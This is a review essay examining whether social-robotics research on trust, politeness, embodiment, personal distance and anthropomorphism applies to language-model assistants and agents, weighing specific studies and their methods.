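# Whether social robotics research on alignment carries over to language-model assistants and agents

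## Two research fields and what it means for a finding to carry over

Human–robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people and robots deal with each other. Much of the work concerns social robots, which are built to interact with people through speech, gesture or other social behaviour. Examples include Pepper, a humanoid that has served customers in shops and bank branches, and Paro, a robotic seal designed to be treated like a pet. HRI researchers have spent decades studying how far people trust such machines, how a machine can learn social rules, when it should refuse an order, and what happens when people treat it as human. Software built on large language models now raises the same questions, though most of it has no body and it affects far more people. How much the robot research helps answer them for this software depends on what each study found and what caused the result.

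The textbook *Human–Robot Interaction* (Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to separate HRI from the rest of robotics. A robot that picks up a box in an empty warehouse only has to handle the physics. When it takes the box to a worker, it also has to approach in a way that the worker finds safe and appropriate. The robot's body also shapes what people expect of it. They assume it can see them if it has eyes and talk if it has a mouth. Many researchers consider embodiment, meaning a physical body that shares a space with the user, to be the field's distinguishing feature. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models and excluded chatbots. The review dropped 83 of the 397 articles read in full because the system had no robot body, real or simulated.

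A language model is a large neural network that engineers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions. An assistant is a language model that answers a user in conversation, as ChatGPT does. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It might search the web, edit files and run code, with or without a person watching. The same model can do both jobs. An agent can do harm directly, for example by deleting the wrong files, whereas a bad answer from an assistant usually does harm only when somebody acts on it.

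The two fields use "alignment" to mean different things. Wang and colleagues use it for the phase in which a robot adjusts to the people around it. The robot remembers which topics someone likes, changes how fast it speaks, repairs misunderstandings and keeps to social norms. Some of the systems they reviewed also use data from past encounters to revise their working definition of a norm, such as how close is too close. For language models, alignment means training a general model to act on human intentions and values. Developers do much of this before release, without knowing who will use the model or being able to list every purpose it will be used for. Learning the habits of one household is therefore enough for a robot to count as aligned in the robotics sense, even if its behavior would bother the neighbors, but it would not be enough for a language model.

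### How robot researchers run their studies

Most robot studies take place in a laboratory, where one person meets one robot for a task and a length of time that the experimenter fixes. This control lets researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the robot and so work out what caused a difference. But laboratory work mostly covers what Bartneck and colleagues call "the first 10 minutes of HRI". People who have never met a robot react partly to the novelty, and their attitude changes over time, whereas many people who use an assistant have been using it for months. Sessions with one person and one robot also don't show how people behave in groups. Their textbook cites a 2015 study by Brščić and colleagues in a shopping mall, where children abused a robot only when they were in a group.

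Such things show up in field studies, where people meet the robot in a mall, a school or a home and can ignore it. These studies are still relatively rare, and noise or bystanders can affect the result as much as the robot does.

Video vignettes are cheaper than live studies. Participants watch a recording of a robot with another person and answer questions about it online. In one such study, described in *Vid2Real HRI* (2024), viewers rated, among other things, whether the robot notices human presence, whether it can figure out what people think, and whether the person in the video responded as the viewer would have. The last item measures only how viewers predict they would behave, which is much weaker evidence than their actual behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much the video format distorts results. According to Bartneck and colleagues, Dautenhahn and colleagues argued in 2006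 that video and live encounters are broadly equivalent, while Bainbridge and colleagues found in 2011 that people had a more positive experience with a robot that was physically present. Video studies are useful for comparison with assistants because viewers' reactions cannot depend on sharing a space with the robot, though they may still depend on seeing its body.

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls a machine that participants believe is autonomous. Researchers use the method when the robot they want to study does not exist yet or keeps misunderstanding people. *Too good to be true* (2024) used it to study how people respond when a robot offers them a free gift. The operator practised in a pilot study, followed the same detailed script with every participant and watched them through the robot's cameras from several metres away. He was also the main researcher and knew the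 hypotheses. Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, warn that experimenters unintentionally reveal their expectations, and recommend not letting them know which condition they are running where possible. A script reduces that risk but does not remove it. Participants may also realise that a person is controlling the robot, and *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior* (2023) describes pilot studies that examined, among other things, the clues that could reveal the operator.

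Participants in many of these studies met a machine that appeared to understand nearly everything they said, because a hidden human operator was controlling it. Robots could not do that on their own at the time, and assistants now come much closer. In some respects, then, an old Wizard of Oz robot is more like a present-day assistant than like the autonomous robots of its own day. In 2024, Bartneck and colleagues still cautioned that faking a serious and prolonged conversation would present participants with a very unrealistic level of capability, but that caution is already dated. Wang and colleagues report that one team has already replaced the human operator with GPT-3, an early large language model, to keep a human actor's expectations from affecting the experiment.

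Whatever the format of a study, researchers have to decide what to measure. To study trust, they can give people a questionnaire or watch what they do. Hoffman and Zhao list behavioural measures from earlier work, including whether people let a robot into a secure building, obey it in an emergency or give it money in an economic game. People's answers often correlate only weakly with their actions. In a 2013 experiment that Bartneck and colleagues summarise, Salem and colleagues had ASIMO, a humanoid robot from Honda, make gestures while it spoke. When the gestures did not match the words, people rated the robot even more favourably but did worse at the task, so researchers relying only on a questionnaire would have favoured the mismatched gestures.

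### Findings about people, about machines and about measurement

Robot research includes several kinds of claims, and some are more likely than others to hold outside robotics. Some findings concern how people react, such as the one about the children in the mall. These have a fair chance of carrying over, because someone who met a robot in 2015 may well talk to an assistant today and brings the same habits to both. They are less likely to carry over if the reaction depended on something that only the robot had.

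Other findings concern how to design a machine. In one project that Bartneck and colleagues describe, Zhou and colleagues (2022) measured how people pass one another in social settings, then programmed a Pepper robot to move the same way, and found that people felt more at ease near it. The code is of no use to a chatbot, but chatbot designers might be able to use the procedure, which is to observe what people do among themselves, build that behavior into the machine, and check whether users notice. People can easily confuse the code with the procedure when somebody claims that robotics has already solved a problem.

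Other findings concern how to measure reactions or designs. Ratings and behaviour can diverge, first encounters are misleading, and the order in which people meet two systems can affect which one they prefer. These problems come almost entirely from the difficulty of studying people, not from robot hardware, so anyone who runs an experiment on assistants faces them too. These findings therefore carry over best, however strong or weak the robot results themselves are.

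### A test for carrying over

Most robot findings have the form *a machine with property S, when people P meet it in setting T, produces outcome O*. Such a finding carries over to an assistant or agent only if whatever produced O is also present there.

The hard part is identifying "whatever produced O". A robot in an experiment has a body, a voice, a face, a certain size, some novelty value and perhaps a hidden operator. An experiment that compares the whole robot with no robot cannot show which of these caused the outcome. Hoffman and Zhao recommend mediation analysis for this purpose, which measures an intermediate step between cause and outcome. Their running example is a robot that walks beside a person and adapts its path to theirs. If people trust the adaptive robot more because it makes them feel safer, the feeling of safety mediates the effect. A researcher who knows that can ask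 whether anything about an assistant produces a similar feeling. Without that knowledge, researchers can only compare the surface features of the two machines, and an assistant and a humanoid share few of those apart from talk.

Finding the same cause in an assistant is necessary but not enough, because P and T may differ too. In *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, a commentary on the primer, Fischer objects that too narrow a view of method draws attention away from how contexts, people, cultures and expectations influence the way people interpret social signals. She has a point, and it applies more strongly across technologies than within one. A volunteer who meets a robot in a university laboratory for ten minutes and an office worker who has an assistant open all day differ in what they expect and what they stand to lose. Hoffman and Zhao treat such differences as moderators, factors that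 can strengthen, weaken or reverse an effect. In their example, dog owners might trust the walking robot more than other people do.

For this reason "does it carry over?" has three possible affirmative answers, of increasing strength.

- A finding carries over as a question if it gives a good reason to run the corresponding experiment on assistants or agents. It offers no forecast of the result. A plausible argument about causes is enough.
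- It carries over in direction if the effect has the same sign: what raised trust in the robot also raises trust in the assistant. This takes an experiment on language models, or unusually good evidence that the same cause is at work and that nothing in the new setting reverses it.
- It carries over in size if the effect is about as large. Only comparable measurements on both kinds of system can establish this, and the outcome has to exist in the same units for both.

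If the size of an effect carries over from robots to language models, so does its direction, but the direction can carry over without the size. People who cite robot studies in arguments about chatbots often have support only for a claim about direction, but write as if they had it for size too.

### An example: keeping one's distance

People keep a certain distance from a robot. The anthropologist Edward Hall and his colleagues divided the space around a person into four zones, which Bartneck and colleagues give as intimate (up to about half a metre), personal (up to 1.2 metres), social (up to about 4 metres) and public (beyond that). Bartneck and colleagues also describe a 2005 study in which Walters and colleagues measured how close a robot could come before people felt uncomfortable. They report that most people preferred the robot to stay at a personal or social distance, and some were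 happy to have it closer. Hüttenrauch and colleagues found in 2006 that people preferred a robot to stand at distances taken from these human zones.

In the form above, S is a body that can move towards someone, P is the group of people the researchers recruited, T is a place with room to step back, and O is a gap of somewhere between half a metre and 4 metres. (T matters. On a packed commuter train the same people put up with strangers at a few centimetres.)

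The gap could come from caution about a heavy machine that might bump into someone, or from a social rule about how near a stranger may come, which people extend to the robot. The textbook's example of a robot in a corridor suggests that people react to more than the risk of collision. A robot that drives straight at a person and swerves at the last moment hits nobody, but people may still see it as aggressive. The textbook's drone example is harder to interpret. Runners who exercised with a drone enjoyed it less when it flew behind them because they felt chased, and being chased is both rude and alarming.

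An assistant in a chat window has no position in the room, so there is no distance to measure, and neither the size nor the direction of the effect can carry over. If a social rule explains the effect, rather than caution about collisions, a similar rule might still apply to assistants, because people guard more than the space around their bodies. Experiments could reasonably test whether users withdraw when an assistant asks something personal too early, or when an agent opens a private folder it did not need. But these experiments would measure what people disclose or which permissions they grant, and the robot data don't help predict either. If the same language model runs in a Pepper robot, the original finding becomes relevant again, because the model then has a body.

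The engineering that keeps a robot at the right distance, with laser range finders and path planners, likewise has no use in a chat window. The lesson about measurement carries over better. Hoffman and Zhao point out that a person may stand close to a robot because they feel safe or because they are curious, so distance alone does not reveal what they think of it. Similarly, someone who accepts an assistant's answer within two seconds may trust it or may not care whether it is right, and the click log would be the same in both cases.

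## Whether social responses to machines need a body

A chat assistant cannot enter someone's personal space, but it can ask questions, give praise and wait its turn. If these behaviors are enough to make people respond socially, a good deal of robot research could apply to assistants. Much less of it applies if people respond only to a body in the room. Researchers debated this long before language models, and some argued that almost any machine, however simple, can prompt a social response.

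In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) drew on thirty-five of their own studies to argue that people respond to computers, television and new media as they respond to real people and places. They thought that everyone does this, and that plain text and pictures on ordinary equipment are enough to prompt it. Researchers call the part about computers "computers are social actors", or CASA, which is narrower than the book's full argument. As *Talking body* describes it, CASA covers technologies that people perceive as showing social cues and some agency, whereas the book also covers things like objects flying towards the viewer on a screen.

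Reeves and Nass explain the effect by evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people developed automatic social reactions and had no need to check what they were reacting to. A puppet or a computer can set off the same reactions. People can override them, but this takes effort, and they tend to fail when tired or busy. Their participants knew that a computer has no feelings and were considerate to it anyway, so Reeves and Nass did not think this was anthropomorphism, the mistaken belief that an object is human. If the explanation is right, a machine needs no body to get a social response, and years of experience with computers should not wear the response away.

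### Politeness towards a desktop computer

People speak more kindly about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does. In the best-known CASA experiment, Nass and colleagues (1994) reported that people extend this courtesy to computers. Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment from the original scripts in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*.

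Each participant sat at a computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and then gave a 12-question test. The computer told every participant that they had answered the same eight questions correctly, and it praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer's performance, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. The experimenters had removed nearly everything that might make a machine seem human, since the program had no face or voice and called itself "this computer", never "I".

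In the original study, with ten Stanford students in each condition, those who gave their ratings on the same computer averaged 5.6 out of 10, and those who used another computer averaged 4.5. Ratings also varied less on the same computer, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. Heyselaar tested 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands and found an average of 5.7 in both conditions and no difference in variation.

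Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large between the studies. The original difference, calculated from the published test statistic, was about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for an effect of this kind. With ten people per group, only a large difference can reach statistical significance, so the effects reported in small studies tend to be overestimates. Heyselaar's estimate is close to zero, with a margin of error of roughly a third of a standard deviation either way. Her data are therefore compatible with a slight politeness effect, but not with one as large as the original.

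Heyselaar suggests a less damaging explanation, that people in 2022 may have assumed both computers were connected through the cloud and so been polite to both. The averages fit this, since her different-computer group rated the tutor about as highly as the original same-computer group had. But this is weak evidence, because it compares raw scores across thirty years, two countries and two kinds of student. A group answering on paper, which the original experiment had, would have helped settle the question. Heyselaar left it out because switching from screen to paper could itself change the answers.

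She prefers the explanation that people treat a technology socially while it is new and stop once they are used to it. Participants in the early 1990s used computers for email and word processing and had never used one that commented on their performance. She also cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and rated it lower on intimacy and likability with each conversation. Her classification of older experiments is less convincing. She counts a car navigation system from 2005 as new enough to produce the effect and a text chatbot from 2003 as too familiar, though surely far more people had never used either than had tired of chatbots.

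A later preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports no effect in adults aged 18 to 29 but still finds one in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. It attributes the difference to familiarity. A 50-year-old office worker has probably used computers for longer than a 20-year-old has been alive, so familiarity here cannot mean years of use. Growing up with machines that talk to them might affect people more than total exposure does, but this would need separate testing.

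For assistants, the novelty account implies that robot findings from first encounters would hold for a while and then fade. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts Heyselaar's result but still expects CASA to apply to chatbots, because they are still emerging and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer did. The argument about cues seems stronger, since chatbots are becoming less new. Nass himself later proposed that certain features each prompt polite behaviour, and that people behave more politely when more of them are present. These features include language, a voice, a face, emotion, attention to the user, unpredictability and doing a job that people used to do. An assistant has several of them without a body. A tutoring program that calls itself "this computer" has few, so its failure to get a polite rating in 2022 is poor evidence about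 ChatGPT.

*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that the CASA experiments typically consisted of one session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas chatbots now adapt to a user and keep information from earlier conversations. We therefore can't safely predict from the desktop result whether people will be polite to assistants. Researchers could rerun the politeness experiment by asking users to rate an assistant either in the conversation or on a separate form, and then asking again after six months.

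People who treat computers socially may still not treat them as they would a person. The politeness experiment compares two computers and has no human tutor, so it cannot show that people are equally polite to both. Experiments that did compare computers with humans found differences. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, used a structured text conversation and concluded that people behave differently with computers and with people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants did more to appease or engage an interviewer presented as human than a computer interviewer. These results are compatible with a weaker form of CASA, in which people give a machine some of the courtesy they would give a person. That weaker form is the one that matters for whether robot findings carry over to assistants, because a finding can hold in the same direction for both even if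 people give both less courtesy than they give other people.

### Theories that set talking robots apart

According to CASA, people can respond socially to any technology that they perceive as showing social cues and some agency, so robots have no special status. Several robot researchers disagree and think that a talking robot has a status of its own. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) summarise three such theories in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*.

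Peter Kahn's *new ontological category* hypothesis holds that people place robots in a category apart from both living agents and ordinary machines. If so, asking whether someone sees a robot as a person or as a tool leaves out the answer they would give.

In Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer's *depiction theory*, people see a social robot as an interactive depiction of a social agent, much as they see a puppet or a character in a play. Reeves and Nass describe a congressional hearing where the entertainer Shari Lewis had her puppet Lamb Chop make a statement about television violence, and a senator asked Lewis whether she agreed with it. They think the puppet fooled an old part of the senator's brain. Under depiction theory, he need not have been fooled. He could talk about Lamb Chop's opinion for the same reason that a theatregoer can talk about Hamlet's, and he could stop doing so whenever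 he liked.

Ryan Jackson and Tom Williams's *social agency theory* holds that a robot's command of language gives it outsized social and moral agency. In *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, they trace the idea back to Nagao and Takeuchi, who in the 1990s called a computer a social agent if it was both social and autonomous. Nagao and Takeuchi also required a social interaction to follow rules such as turn-taking, involve more than two participants, and take place in a particular situation through several channels at once. A typed exchange between one user and an assistant follows turn-taking but has only two participants, so it fails at least one of these requirements. Jackson and Williams do not adopt all of them, so an assistant's failure to meet them does not settle whether it has social agency under their theory.

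None of the three theories clearly makes a body the deciding factor. A companion chatbot with a name and a life story is also a depiction of a social agent. People who are unsure whether to call an assistant a tool may be putting it in Kahn's extra category or a related one. Jackson and Williams stress language, which is what assistants are best at. The theories were developed for robots when robots were the most convincing talking machines available. Only a comparison that keeps the words the same and changes the body can show how much of the special status is specific to robots.

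### The same system with and without a body

Before language models, most experiments on whether a body matters compared a robot in the room with something on a screen. Jamy Li surveyed 33 of these experiments in *The benefit of being physically present* (2015). Physically present robots tended to be more persuasive, and were viewed more favourably, than the same robots on video or animated characters. People responded in much the same way to robots on video and animated characters. Li concluded that presence in the room mattered more than having a physical body. The survey counted the direction of results, so it does not show how large the advantage was. It also compared robots with characters that people could see, whereas a text assistant usually has no visible character.

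Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, ran a comparison closer to the one needed here. They connected the same model, a version of GPT-3.5, to a text window, a voice and a Pepper robot. For the voice condition they hid Pepper behind a screen, so the voice and speech recognition stayed the same and only the visible body changed. Each of the 32 participants used all three versions on one of four tasks, with eight people per task. The tasks were learning to make a café drink, haggling over a second-hand item, choosing what to pack for a trip, and inventing a story.

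The questionnaires showed no significant differences in how human, lifelike, likeable or intelligent participants found the three versions. Satisfaction was higher with text than with voice, and marginally higher with text than with the robot. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the spoken versions mishearing and interrupting people. The study therefore can't show that people prefer text to a robot that hears well, and speech recognition from that time is a poor guide to current systems. With so few participants and such varied answers, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of the body on the ratings.

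The comparison between the hidden and the visible Pepper is more useful. Participants had more failed exchanges with the hidden robot, although the equipment was identical. Some said they couldn't tell when to speak. The visible robot tilted its head or lowered its arms when it had finished speaking. So the body helped partly by signaling when to take turns, which a voice assistant could do with a light or a tone.

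Preferences in the interviews depended on the task. Participants preferred the robot for making drinks, where they needed their hands, and for haggling, where several wanted rapport with the seller. They preferred text for packing and storytelling because it was faster, left a record and gave them time to think. Some disliked the robot looking at them while they tried to think of ideas. One also found its gestures creepy because it spoke so well but the gestures were unrelated to what it was saying, which suggests that a better language model can make a clumsy body harder to accept.

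Researchers have also given a body to Delphi, a model trained to answer moral questions. Participants consulted it either as a humanlike robot or through a web page. They rated both versions highly for moral competence and considered them trustworthy, but were hesitant about relying on such systems in future. Neither version justified its verdicts. A web page was therefore enough for people to credit the system with moral competence, although the robot may still have had some additional effect.

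People can even rate a system lower when it has a face on a screen. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), ten people with psychological training played distressed first-year students seeking support from a language model. Each of them tried it with an animated human face and with a voice alone. Average trust was 7.5 out of 10 for voice alone and 7.05 with the face, and average ratings of how well the conversation addressed the person's concerns were 8.15 and 7.2. The sample was small, the differences were not tested statistically, and the two versions used different companies' voice products. The study also included no physical robot, so it has no bearing on Li's finding about presence.

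The interviews are more informative than the averages. Some participants found the face friendly and easier to talk to. Others found it distracting, and its negative expressions distressed one participant. Several said that a voice alone put less pressure on them, and one could imagine that it belonged to somebody they trusted. These reactions resemble the discomfort with Pepper's gaze during storytelling, though the tasks and machines were different. In both studies, being looked at bothered some people when they had something tentative or private to say.

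Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, measured how much mind and morality people attribute to AI systems before dealing with them. They showed 975 people in the United States pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human. Each participant rated half of the 26 on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system |
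|---|---|---|
| Planning and self-control | Jennie, a robot puppy (21.9) | Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy (39.4) |
| Feeling pain and pleasure | Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner (4.9) | Jennie (16.9) |
| Responsibility for harm it causes | Roomba (23.2) | Tesla Full Self-Driving car (54.6) |
| Wrongness of harming it | Roomba (18.4) | Jennie (35.9) |

A body does not explain this pattern on its own, because machines with bodies appear at both ends. The system that people credited with the most planning is pure software. Two chatbots, Replika and Wysa, scored about as high on responsibility for harm as Sophia, a humanoid robot that gives speeches. Bodies seem to matter more for whether it would be wrong to harm a machine, which makes some sense because it is hard to picture what harming ChatGPT would involve. Jennie and Sophia scored highest on this question, followed by the self-driving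 car and Spot, a four-legged industrial robot. The Roomba was the exception among the machines with bodies.

The systems also differed in purpose, looks and fame, and participants were reacting to descriptions, so the differences in their scores can't be attributed to a body alone. ChatGPT's score for feeling pain and pleasure was statistically indistinguishable from a rock's. That is compatible with Reeves and Nass, who never claimed that people believe computers have feelings, but it means that asking people what they believe about a computer is a bad way to find out whether they will be polite to it.

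### Persuasion without a body

Hanson and colleagues conclude from the three theories that social robots with language have a "unique persuasive power" over people, greater than that of other technologies. They cite studies in which people trusted robots, formed bonds with them or gave in to their influence. Such studies can show that robots influence people, but showing that this power is unique would require comparing a robot with something else that delivers the same message.

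Li's survey offers some support for the view that a body matters, because it found that robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen. But those robots had limited language by current standards, and the comparison kept their words the same. It could therefore show what physical presence adds to a script, but not how persuasive better words could be without it.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that text-based AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. These comparisons were between AI and people, so they do not show whether the same arguments would have worked better or worse from a robot. Testing that would require a condition in which a robot delivers them.

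The claim about unique power can mean two things. If it means that only a robot can exert strong interpersonal influence, it is hard to reconcile with the donation result, since a system that raises more money than professional fundraisers has such influence. If it means that a robot persuades somewhat more than a text window using the same words, it may well be true, and Li's survey is a reason to expect it. These studies don't show how large that advantage would be for a current model. In Kim and colleagues' haggling task, some participants were less willing to negotiate over expensive items with the text version, which hints at an advantage, but the study involved eight people and did not measure persuasion.

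Studies of how robots influence people should not reassure anyone about assistants. Robot researchers appear to have found a real risk but tied it too closely to robots. A designer who reads that robots are persuasive because they are physically present might therefore assume that a chat window is safe.

### Findings that depend on sharing a space

Some findings about robots do not apply to machines without bodies, and the clearest example is how far away people prefer a robot to be. A screen can partly imitate physical closeness. Reeves and Nass report that pictures of things moving towards the viewer produce physical arousal in the brain, and they describe a televised debate in which viewers warmed to a candidate who walked towards the questioner and so seemed to come closer to them. An animated assistant that fills the screen might likewise seem pushy. Text cannot imitate closeness in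 this way, and neither text nor an animated assistant can physically get in a user's way.

A face on a screen can partly reproduce the effect of a robot's gaze, but an interface without a face cannot. In Kim and colleagues' study, a participant learning to make a drink worked harder to "impress the robot, because he is watching me", and another felt more at ease inventing a story in text, where there was no accountability. Yet in every version, the researchers filmed the sessions and sent the prompts to the same company's servers. People felt observed because of a pair of eyes, and who was recording them had little to do with it. Findings about how people behave under a robot's gaze are therefore weak evidence about how they behave with a text assistant, which can keep every word without looking at anyone. Users may be less guarded with a text assistant than they should be.

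A robot pet such as Jennie responds when someone strokes it. Any comfort this gives depends on touch, which a chat window can't offer. Companion chatbots may also comfort people, but separate studies would have to establish that, because the cause would be different.

The most important thing agents lose by not having a body is readable motion. When a robot reaches for a cup, a person nearby can see which cup it is reaching for and has a moment to object. An agent that deletes a folder gives no such warning unless its designers add one, for instance by having it display the planned step and wait. That notice only works if somebody reads it in time, just as Pepper's tilted head worked because somebody was looking at Pepper.

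## Anthropomorphism in robots and in assistants

People took Pepper's tilted head as a sign that it was their turn to speak, and they could do this without an opinion about whether Pepper has a mind. Other cues work by suggesting that a machine has one. Researchers call the response to such cues anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. The term covers much more than the mistaken belief that an object is a person, which Reeves and Nass ruled out as an explanation. Someone who complains that the printer hates them is anthropomorphising it slightly.

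A cue leads people to attribute a human trait to a machine, expect the behaviour that usually goes with that trait, and change their own behaviour accordingly. Suppose an assistant that stores earlier conversations opens a new one by asking how the user's job interview went. The user takes the question as a sign of interest. Interested people are usually discreet, so the user expects discretion and says things about their employer that they would never type into a search engine. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* that people may tell more to an AI they regard as a friend, although the information goes to the company that runs it. The user's mistake is to expect the discretion that a friend who remembered the interview would probably show. The assistant's question shows that the earlier conversation was stored,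 but gives no evidence about who can read it.

A humanlike cue can change what people think of a machine without changing how they behave. Many studies measure only what people think, so their results are easy to mistake for evidence about behavior.

### When people anthropomorphise

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) names three factors that make people more or less likely to anthropomorphise. The first is elicited agent knowledge. People know best what it is like to be a person, and they apply that knowledge to a machine when it comes to mind easily and seems to fit. Both a face and a well-formed sentence bring it to mind. The second is effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings. Supposing that a machine wants something is a quick way to guess what it will do next. The third is sociality motivation, the wish for company, so the theory predicts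 more anthropomorphism among people who lack social connection.

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested effectance motivation in five studies. People anthropomorphised a nonhuman agent more when the researchers made it seem less predictable or gave them a stronger incentive to master it.

Assistants should encourage anthropomorphism on all three of the factors that Epley and colleagues describe. They produce the kind of language that people used to get only from other people, they can give different answers to the same question, and they are available at any hour to someone who has nobody else to talk to. Reeves and Nass expected everyone to respond socially to machines, whereas Epley and colleagues expect the response to vary with the person and the situation.

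Their theory also suggests another explanation for why Heyselaar could not replicate the politeness experiment. A program that gave out facts and praised itself may have puzzled students in the early 1990s, while students in 2022 could see how it worked. If so, the effect disappeared because the program had become predictable, and years of computer use mattered little. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving long-standing users of an assistant a version whose answers vary more.

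### Human-like robots and the uncanny valley

Because robots have bodies, their human-like cues include faces, limbs and movement. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) pooled 78 studies with around 6,000 participants to test whether such features help. It found a medium-sized positive effect overall, which was most consistent for robots in social roles. But most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot, and the pooled results showed no benefit for perceived safety, empathy or task performance. There is therefore good evidence that human-like features change what people think of a robot, but much less evidence that they help people complete tasks with it.

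The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like robots more as they become more human-like, but only up to a point. He suggested that liking drops sharply when a robot is almost human, and recovers only when people can no longer tell the robot from a person. This drop is known as the uncanny valley. One common explanation is that a nearly human face leads people to expect human detail, so a smile that comes half a second late disturbs them, though they would not notice the same delay in a toy.

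The uncanny valley is less well established than its fame suggests. *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs) combined studies that used the Godspeed scales, a standard questionnaire for rating robots, but too few of them included highly human-like robots to support any conclusion about the drop. Researchers also measure the valley in very different ways. *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) lists outcomes that include ratings of eeriness and familiarity, how long people look, and whether they avoid looking.

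### Cues made of words

An assistant's cues are mostly linguistic. It says "I", states feelings, adopts a friendly tone and refers to earlier conversations. Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, add conversational habits such as paraphrasing the user and asking follow-up questions. They argue that these habits make an exchange feel reciprocal because users fill in the missing context. The result resembles a parasocial relationship, the one-sided bond a fan can feel with a celebrity. Their paper is a conceptual framework, so it gives reasons to test these cues but does not measure their effects.

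Kadambi and colleagues did test some of them, by having 115 people, mostly students in Los Angeles, chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 participants, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, the instructions did the same for cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Each participant had two exchanges with each of the nine combinations in their group, for a total of over 2,000 exchanges, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 after each pair of exchanges.

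| Raised from minimal to maximal | Human-likeness | Trust | Usefulness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.53 | +0.76 |
| Competence | no significant effect | +2.31 | +3.02 | +0.41 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +0.24 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no significant effect | no significant effect | +0.27 |

Participants also rated their frustration and how similar the chatbot was to themselves. Warmth and cognitive empathy affected all six outcomes, and competence affected all but human-likeness. Personal topics made the chatbot seem more human than factual ones did, but no more trustworthy.

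Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Some of that gap comes from the study's design, because a chatbot instructed to be minimally competent gives bad answers, and few products on sale are that poor. Raising competence from medium to maximal increased trust by only about a third of a point, and raising warmth by the same step had no measurable effect.

The cognitive-empathy result needs more caution, because those instructions raised participants' ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.80 points but of its perspective-taking by only 0.31. People may have trusted the more "empathic" versions simply because the answers were better. Kadambi and colleagues also say that warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human, but their test for an interaction between warmth and competence was not significant.

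A survey of regular users appears to show a different result for trust. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science. The students' trust in ChatGPT was not significantly correlated with how human-like they found it (0.135). Its correlation with perceived expertise was 0.551.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. Kadambi and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth and competence, but never tested whether seeming human makes people trust it. Raising warmth increased both human-likeness and trust, while raising competence increased trust a great deal but barely changed human-likeness. Their published differences imply a correlation of only about 0.25 between average human-likeness and average trust across the nine versions in the warmth and competence group. With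 115 students, the Edinburgh figure is compatible with correlations from roughly −0.05 to 0.31, a range that includes both 0.25 and zero.

The survey also compared people who were all using much the same product, so it could not show what would happen if the product became warmer. The students also knew ChatGPT well. One had trusted it for gathering information until he looked up its references and found they did not exist. A friendly tone probably matters more when somebody has seen only two answers. Still, in both studies, people's trust followed how capable the system seemed far more closely than how human it seemed.

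Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed four of the students, and two disliked the human-like touches. One found ChatGPT "absolutely terrifying" but thought Siri, Apple's older voice assistant, merely clumsy. This is the pattern Mori described, in which people tolerate a clumsy machine but find a nearly human one disturbing. The other distrusted any attempt to be human-like because "I feel like I'm being tricked". A better imitation would strengthen her objection, whereas Mori expected people to like the machine again once the imitation was perfect. Two interviews can't show that either reaction is common, but they suggest that an experiment on text should ask people why they feel uneasy.

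### Comforting a chatbot

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, studied both what people write to a chatbot and how they rate it. They had 244 people label pictures together with a chatbot that all of them knew was an AI. The chatbot got the first 12 pictures right and the remaining eight wrong, then apologised and blamed dust, poor cooling and long working hours.

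The researchers varied three cues independently. The chatbot was either "Jamie", with a human silhouette as its picture, or "AI-Bot-002", with a robot picture. It either expressed sadness and self-blame or gave the same explanation factually, and it either used emojis or did not.

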